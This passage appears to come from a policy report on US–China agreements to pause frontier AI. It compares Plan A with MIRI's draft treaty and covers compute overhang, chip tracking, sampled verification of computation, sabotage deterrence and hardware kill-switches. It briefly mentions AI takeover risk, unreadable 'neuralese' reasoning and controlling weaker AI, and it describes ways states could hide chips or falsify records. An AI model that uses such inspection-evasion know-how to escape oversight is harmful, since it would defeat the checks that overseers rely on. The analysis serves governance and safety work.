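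If the two countries have equal AI as well as equal compute, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement then makes sense only if a small lead is harmless. The agreement can last 12.4 months if a country needs a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress before it can do serious damage, but it can never start if six months' worth is enough. Anyone who expects slight advantages in AI to be decisive has particular reason to doubt a treaty between equals.

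### What happens if the pause collapses

Gan's calculation ends when a follower catches up with the paused leader. Tom Davidson is more concerned with how fast AI would improve after that. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026, he argued that the AI Futures Project's plan would create a dangerous overhang of unused chips and methods. The title compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the streets with dry wood.

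Plan A holds back improvements in methods from about 2030 while letting compute grow. It projects that compute will grow by 0.7 powers of ten a year at first, which is about fivefold, and by 0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten a year from 2034. At the faster rate, compute grows roughly a hundredfold in three years, by the start of 2033. Four years at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add up to 4 powers of ten, so compute in 2040 is about 10,000 times its original level.

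Davidson uses Plan A's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would make progress about 25 times as fast as in 2030 (5 × 5), and four by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). An advance that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

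Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate in August. He guessed that ten times as much compute would make progress about three times as fast. Gan's assumption about research implies nearly the same, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. The two estimates give very different results after four steps:

| Compute compared with 2030 | If each tenfold rise gives 5× speed | If each tenfold rise gives 3× speed |
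|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | A year's progress in 15 days | A year's progress in 41 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | A year's progress in 14 hours | A year's progress in 4.5 days |

Both columns probably exaggerate the effect. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips a project has. If researchers must wait a week for the result of one trial before designing the next, more chips let them run more trials at once but don't shorten the wait. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the advance would still take about 37 days even if everything else became 625 times as fast. Nobody knows how much of AI research is like this, and AI might find ways to avoid some of the waiting. But even 37 days is very little time for two governments to discover a breakout, agree on what it means and respond.

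The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and the participating governments decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated would have a list of forbidden improvements to apply all at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to try cheating. Forethought points out that this could make the pause unstable, because a government that feared someone else would cheat might cheat first.

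How much harm the overhang would do depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an uncontrolled advance would almost certainly have been fatal anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a runaway advance, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. Davidson still supports the basic idea of a slowdown and thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over.

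Davidson also worries that a failed deal would leave China much stronger. Plan A would reduce the American advantage over China in compute from about 10:1 to less than 2:1 by 2040, and published research would let Chinese developers learn the best methods. Plan A treats this partly as a benefit, since Kokotajlo wants several countries to have leading AI companies so that no single government or firm controls the technology. But the policy would also make the two countries more alike, which in Gan's model gives each less time to respond to cheating.

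### Limit chips or limit methods?

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, at least initially. Governments would ban new computing capacity and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, a race would begin with far fewer chips. In Gan's model, the ban would also keep the response window from shrinking, because the window shrinks only while the follower's compute grows.

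Plan A favors letting the stock of chips grow because inspectors can find and guard chips, whereas any secret project can use a better algorithm once it is public. Better algorithms also help a country with a small hidden stock of chips more if everyone else's stock is frozen, because its hidden chips are then a larger share of the total.

Extra compute may also make AI safer at a given level of ability. Developers could use large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read, even if a smaller model could do the same work more efficiently with "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read. Forethought accepts that this is a major advantage, but expects that researchers will eventually have to make neuralese safe anyway, because otherwise it would always be a temptation to cheat. Davidson suggests they do this gradually, with help from weaker AI that they already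 know how to control.

Davidson suggests reducing leaks by strengthening security and favoring methods that work well only with enormous amounts of compute. Companies could also design software and chips to fit each other so closely that stolen software would run badly on other chips. But a general insight that a researcher can explain in a sentence would still be very hard to contain.

Davidson's best argument for starting with a limit on chips is that governments could change course later. If better methods turned out to be too dangerous, they could allow more data centres, though building them would take time. If they had instead started by building data centres and then found that they could not check them reliably, they would have to destroy enormously valuable property. But the argument overlooks that any methods researchers discovered while chips were limited could not be taken back,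 whereas chips can at least be destroyed, even if their owners object.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A, if the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the data centres built under it and return to roughly the compute they had before. He said the plan could work without this safeguard but would be riskier. Davidson doubts that governments would destroy so much of their own economies. If they didn't, the full overhang would remain.

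Plan A would also slow the growth of compute after 2034, which gives its five-year pause a better chance than Gan's main example suggests. If compute grows by 0.2 powers of ten a year and a cheat needs a 12-month lead to do serious damage, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives an agreement that lasts about 2.6 years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly six years, enough for the whole pause. These numbers are at least as uncertain as Gan's payoffs, and they apply to a pause at a lower level of AI than Plan A intends. But they suggest that a limit on chip growth and cheap, reliable inspections could together make a five-year pause possible, even between equals.

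## Checking and enforcing a limit

Governments can already count new chips and find large data centres. Seeing what the chips are computing would require equipment that engineers are still developing. Inspections only reveal cheating, so the parties to an agreement would also need a response harsh enough to deter it.

### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. A country can use some of them, such as satellites, on its own. Others require inspectors on the other country's territory or an agreement about the chips. On-site inspections can reveal much more than satellites, but governments may see them as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

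Compute is a sensible place to start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from a few factories, so auditors could record each chip as it leaves and track it until it is installed in a declared data centre.

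Existing chips are harder to trace. Sales records show who bought most of them, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for data centres. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellite images can show its substations, power lines and waste heat. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends such images as an independent check because company publications alone don't reliably show what companies are building.

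Small groups of chips are much harder to find than large ones, but they also take much longer to train a model. Scher and colleagues estimate both for their own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
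| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

A higher limit would be much easier to check. At the same speeds, 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so only a cluster large enough for satellites to see could break it quickly. But developers could legally train much stronger models. A low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but inspectors would have to search for clusters that might fit in an ordinary office.

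### Seeing what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. One simple method is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so the owner could keep serving customers but could not practically train a large model. New training methods might need less communication, so inspectors could not rely on slow connections alone.

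Inspectors could also check a sample of the computing work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices on the network cables that record what goes into and comes out of the chips. The owner commits to these records before it knows which ones inspectors will examine. Inspectors then pick some at random and repeat the calculations on isolated computers to check whether the declared program produces the recorded result. Because the choice is random, a small sample can be enough to detect widespread cheating. If inspectors repeated 1% of the calculations, a country that had falsified 300 records would have about a 5% chance of escaping notice.

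This works only if a program gives exactly the same result each time it runs, and much AI software does not. Developers can remove the variation, often with little loss of speed, but they would have to do so for every program in the data centre and check again after each update.

States will also worry about their secrets, since a record of what goes into a model may contain a company's methods or an intelligence officer's questions. Lawfare describes a cryptographic solution in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. MIRI treats such proofs as an option for when the technology matures. Until then, neither country would have to trust the other's chips, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. They could repeat and compare calculations, watch the equipment, and jointly rely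 on only a few simple components that both can inspect.

Governments would also have to decide what they want to prove. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives some possible claims, such as "this company's internal research uses only a model that has passed certain safety tests" or "this training run follows agreed code and data." Amodo Design is building tools to check such claims, and has asked governments and AI companies which ones matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

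Estimates of when these methods will be ready range from one to five years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to build special-purpose hardware and install it in the data centres. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. Chips that securely enforce rules themselves would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that can withstand a capable state, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

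Plan A's deal begins in 2029, which leaves time to develop most of this. A halt in 2027 would have to rely more on people. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors in the data centres and requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not identify.

### Inspection under MIRI's treaty

The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. Each country updates its register of chips every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. An international technical body tracks new chips from the factory, and the United States and China can limit yearly production to prevent either from stockpiling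 chips for a sudden breakout.

Inspectors also have to enforce the ban on research into better algorithms. This is harder, because a few people with ordinary computers could make a discovery. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the researchers instead. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum abroad.

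If a country suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote against it.

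The veto is less damaging than it looks because the two countries also run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns. A refusal would arouse suspicion, although Iraq showed that it doesn't prove cheating.

The draft focuses on new training. Now that AI does a good deal of AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for, which is harder and exposes more secrets.

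### Inspection under Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. The two governments then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. Plan A estimates that they would trace 98.5% of existing chips. They move nearly all of them to "whitesites", licensed data centres where each side can inspect the other's work.

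The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share is outside it. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before subtracting any that investigators later find, which is more than the estimated total that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computers abroad.

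If 1.5 million H100s could work as a single cluster, they would pass MIRI's training limit in about 11 minutes and Aguirre's in about eight days. Plan A estimates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a long research programme and not just one large model. Such a project might produce a dangerous hacking system much sooner.

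The estimate depends on several guesses about how fast a small project could improve its methods. One reader asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. The planners have no complete answer. They say that many of them had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. They are more confident that starting the deal early would help, because a hidden stock of chips would be far more dangerous if AI were already rapidly improving itself when the deal began.

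If the secret project needed only five years, it could finish before Plan A's pause had even begun.

### Military data centres

Both proposals have to cover armed forces, since a secret military project is the kind of cheating each side fears most. MIRI's draft would still monitor military and intelligence data centres, but the technical body could use more automatic equipment there, admit foreign inspectors less often and take stricter security precautions. Scher and colleagues accept that agencies may want no monitoring, and that other countries may consider special treatment unfair. They still insist on some way of showing that no dangerous AI work is happening at the site.

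Plan A seems stricter. Astral Codex Ten describes a deal in which all chips, new and old, go to sites that both countries audit, and mentions no exception for armed forces. Taken literally, the servers behind the targeting system Maven would have to be in a building open to Chinese inspectors. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting that, or the Chinese army accepting the equivalent.

How much inspectors need to see depends on the kind of limit. To verify that a military site is not training a large model, they might need only slow cables and a few sensors, like the missile-factory sensor under the INF Treaty. But even a power meter could reveal a secret if a headquarters used far more electricity when planning an attack. Inspectors checking a limit on how models are used would see much more, including targets and war plans. Inspections good enough to deter cheating may then expose too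 much, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

Governments might instead agree to let each army keep a fixed number of uninspected chips. This would be easier to accept, and a small allowance would do little harm if the limit were high. Under MIRI's low limit, though, a thousand uninspected chips could train a banned model in 12 days.

### The threat of sabotage

States may be able to deter a rival without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the others through AI. The threat of sabotage should keep any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

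The threat would work in stages. States spy on each other's AI projects, and if a project looks like a bid for dominance, a rival can secretly disrupt it. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the project's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these stages clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

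The threat deters the leading state only if its government believes that rivals would notice the project in time, could do serious damage, and would risk a war. The government must also believe that rivals will leave it alone if it holds back. Otherwise it has nothing to lose by continuing.

Critics object that nobody can say exactly when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company that improves its models a little every month may never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. If the last stage of progress happened very fast inside a data centre, rivals might find out too late. A nervous state might also strike a harmless project.

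Supporters can reply that inspections and a published list of forbidden steps would make the line clearer. A state also doesn't have to be certain before it acts, because mild, covert sabotage is less drastic than war and can be repeated. Supporters add that the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes an essay by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who argue that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is right, frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, and it is safer to discuss the rules beforehand.

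Past attacks on Iran offer some support for the first half of this argument. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. States will evidently use sabotage to delay a technology they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers risked much less than a state would by bombing data centres in China or the United States.

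MIRI's draft treaty includes a similar threat. After sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, countries could use cyberattacks, seizures or air strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence. The other countries would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This promise might prevent some retaliation by bystanders, but it is unlikely to restrain the country under attack, particularly if its government denies cheating.

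### Destroying both sides' data centres

In Plan A, as Forethought describes it, the United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could easily destroy them. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, close to China, and the Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other to keep working. A country that detected cheating would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres, expecting to lose its own in return. Both would keep a store of chips equal to what they had before the deal.

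A country tempted to cheat would hold back only if it expected its rival to find out very quickly and then carry out its threat. Tom Davidson doubts both. He estimates that runaway progress in 2040 might take as little as a day, so inspectors who needed several days might be too late. The cheating country might also have time to save its new model or send troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres, and preventing AI models everywhere from helping anyone look for weaknesses in the inspection system.

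More countries would complicate the plan. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European project by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres it couldn't reach, even though China and Europe might be working together.

Davidson worries most that the wronged country would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might be most of the physical economy.

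The country that had kept the agreement might also prefer to race. If the United States cheated in 2040, China could race with more than half as much compute as the United States. If China instead destroyed both sides' data centres, it would race with a tenth as much, because the surviving stores would restore the old American advantage, and the United States might still have the model it had cheated to build.

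An example with invented numbers shows what China would have to believe for it to make sense to carry out its threat to destroy both sides' data centres. As in the worked example of two racing states, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Suppose that if China races, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 30% chance of catastrophe. If it destroys the data centres, its chance of winning falls to 9% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%, but the damage to its economy is worth −1. Racing is then worth 0.2 − 0.3C, and destruction is worth 0.09 − 0.1C − 1. China should carry out the threat only if C is above 5.55, meaning that it considers a catastrophe worse than losing by more than five times the difference between winning and losing. If destruction lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 25%, C would have to be above 22.

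The reply is that governments would not sign such a deal unless they already considered an uncontrolled race intolerable. With a high enough C, the threat is believable even at this cost. But that belief must last for a decade, through changes of president and after people have grown used to the wealth the data centres produce. Davidson expects enormous pressure from companies, and notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The Plan A team has proposed in response further work on a version that limits compute instead, which would leave less to destroy.

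Davidson also considers a drastic way to make the threat more believable. Governments could let a highly reliable AI system destroy the data centres automatically when it detected a violation. A government that cheated could then no longer hope that its rival would back down. But a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone checked it, and the arrangement would contradict the Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement.

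### Building the rules into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores how a country that broke an agreement could lose much of its computing power without a military attack. Each AI chip would come with a secure processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to check whether the chip's work follows the rules. The countries in the agreement would write the rules together, and the processor would accept changes to them only with valid cryptographic signatures. In a milder version, the hardware would report on compliance but not block anything.

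Scher and colleagues mention two related possibilities, although their draft treaty includes neither. New chips could need regularly renewed approval from several countries to keep running, and those countries would stop renewing it if the chips' owner left the agreement. Or the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut the clusters down.

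These guarantees would make sudden cheating less rewarding because a country that cheated would have to continue with whatever chips still worked. Suppose it could keep only a tenth of its compute. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, an advance that would have taken six months would take 19 months, giving other countries 13 more months to respond. The same hardware could also make it easier to accept a rival's large civilian data centres, since the rival could not quickly turn them to forbidden work.

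This will deter cheating only if each country believes its rival has few chips without the hardware and cannot quickly disable the hardware on the rest. Each must also trust other countries not to cut off its chips for an unrelated reason, such as a dispute over Taiwan. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival switch off the computers that run its hospitals and banks.

The main practical objection is that suitable hardware does not exist yet. Current chips have some security features, but a determined state could probably defeat them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing existing chips would take about four years after engineers finish a secure design. They think modifying existing chips might take only one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

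Advocates can reply that if inspectors watch the building, the hardware only has to resist tampering long enough for them to notice it. Less secure versions could be ready within months and would already help against companies and criminals. To guard against unfair shutdowns, an agreement could require several countries to consent before anyone's chips stopped working, or use hardware that only reports violations. But the more these safeguards protect owners from unfair shutdowns, the weaker the threat of a justified shutdown becomes for an owner who cheats.

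A government can reverse a decision to withhold approval, which is a clear advantage over Plan A's missiles. It could stop a rival's chips while inspectors investigated, and restart them if the alarm proved false. Acting would therefore take less courage, which makes the threat more believable. The rival might stop the government's chips in return, so the losses would still be heavy, but neither country would have to rebuild its factories.

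### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Threats and inspections matter less if rivals do not expect the leading country to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. The paper uses "restraint" to mean limits on how a country uses powerful AI, not a decision to stop building it. Reassurance could therefore accompany a halt, or replace one if the United States was going to advance anyway.

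Anyone can make such a promise, so Patell and Guest look for two kinds of evidence that would be harder to fake. Costly signals either show that a country is sincere, because an aggressive one would not accept the losses involved, or make it damaging for the country to break the promise later. A president who breaks a public commitment, for example, could lose the trust of voters and allies. Foreclosure guarantees go further and make it difficult or impossible for the country to attack in the forbidden way.

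Costly signals work poorly if breaking a promise could bring world domination. An aggressive government could make almost any sacrifice today, wait until its AI had made it supreme, and then break its word. It would have little to fear from allies that no longer mattered, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States had gained from it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem. A sincere president may change his mind once he has the power, or may be succeeded by someone less restrained.

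Foreclosure would solve both problems if it worked. Patell and Guest discuss options that include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, using hardware to prevent models from having certain abilities, and changing the rules for who may use the models and how a country goes to war. The rival would need to verify these measures, so the leader would have to open some of its most secret systems to inspection. A later government could also repeal rules that exist only on paper.

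Reassurance may not have to be perfect, however, because rivals are unsure who, if anyone, will gain a decisive advantage. To use invented numbers, suppose a Chinese leader would attack American data centres only if he saw more than a 5% chance that the United States would use AI to crush China. He thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 6%, so he attacks. If American promises halve his last estimate to 20%, the risk falls to 3% and he waits. But if he were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the same promises would only lower the risk from 40% to 20%, and he would still attack.

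Reassurance is therefore most useful early, while nobody knows who will win or what winning would bring. It may also be needed only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance would protect the United States itself from a war, though critics might call it a needless concession. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to try to make a nuclear war winnable.

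The promise would also have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American national power, even though a company, Google's DeepMind, had built it. They are unlikely to distinguish more carefully between the Pentagon and the companies that now supply its classified networks.
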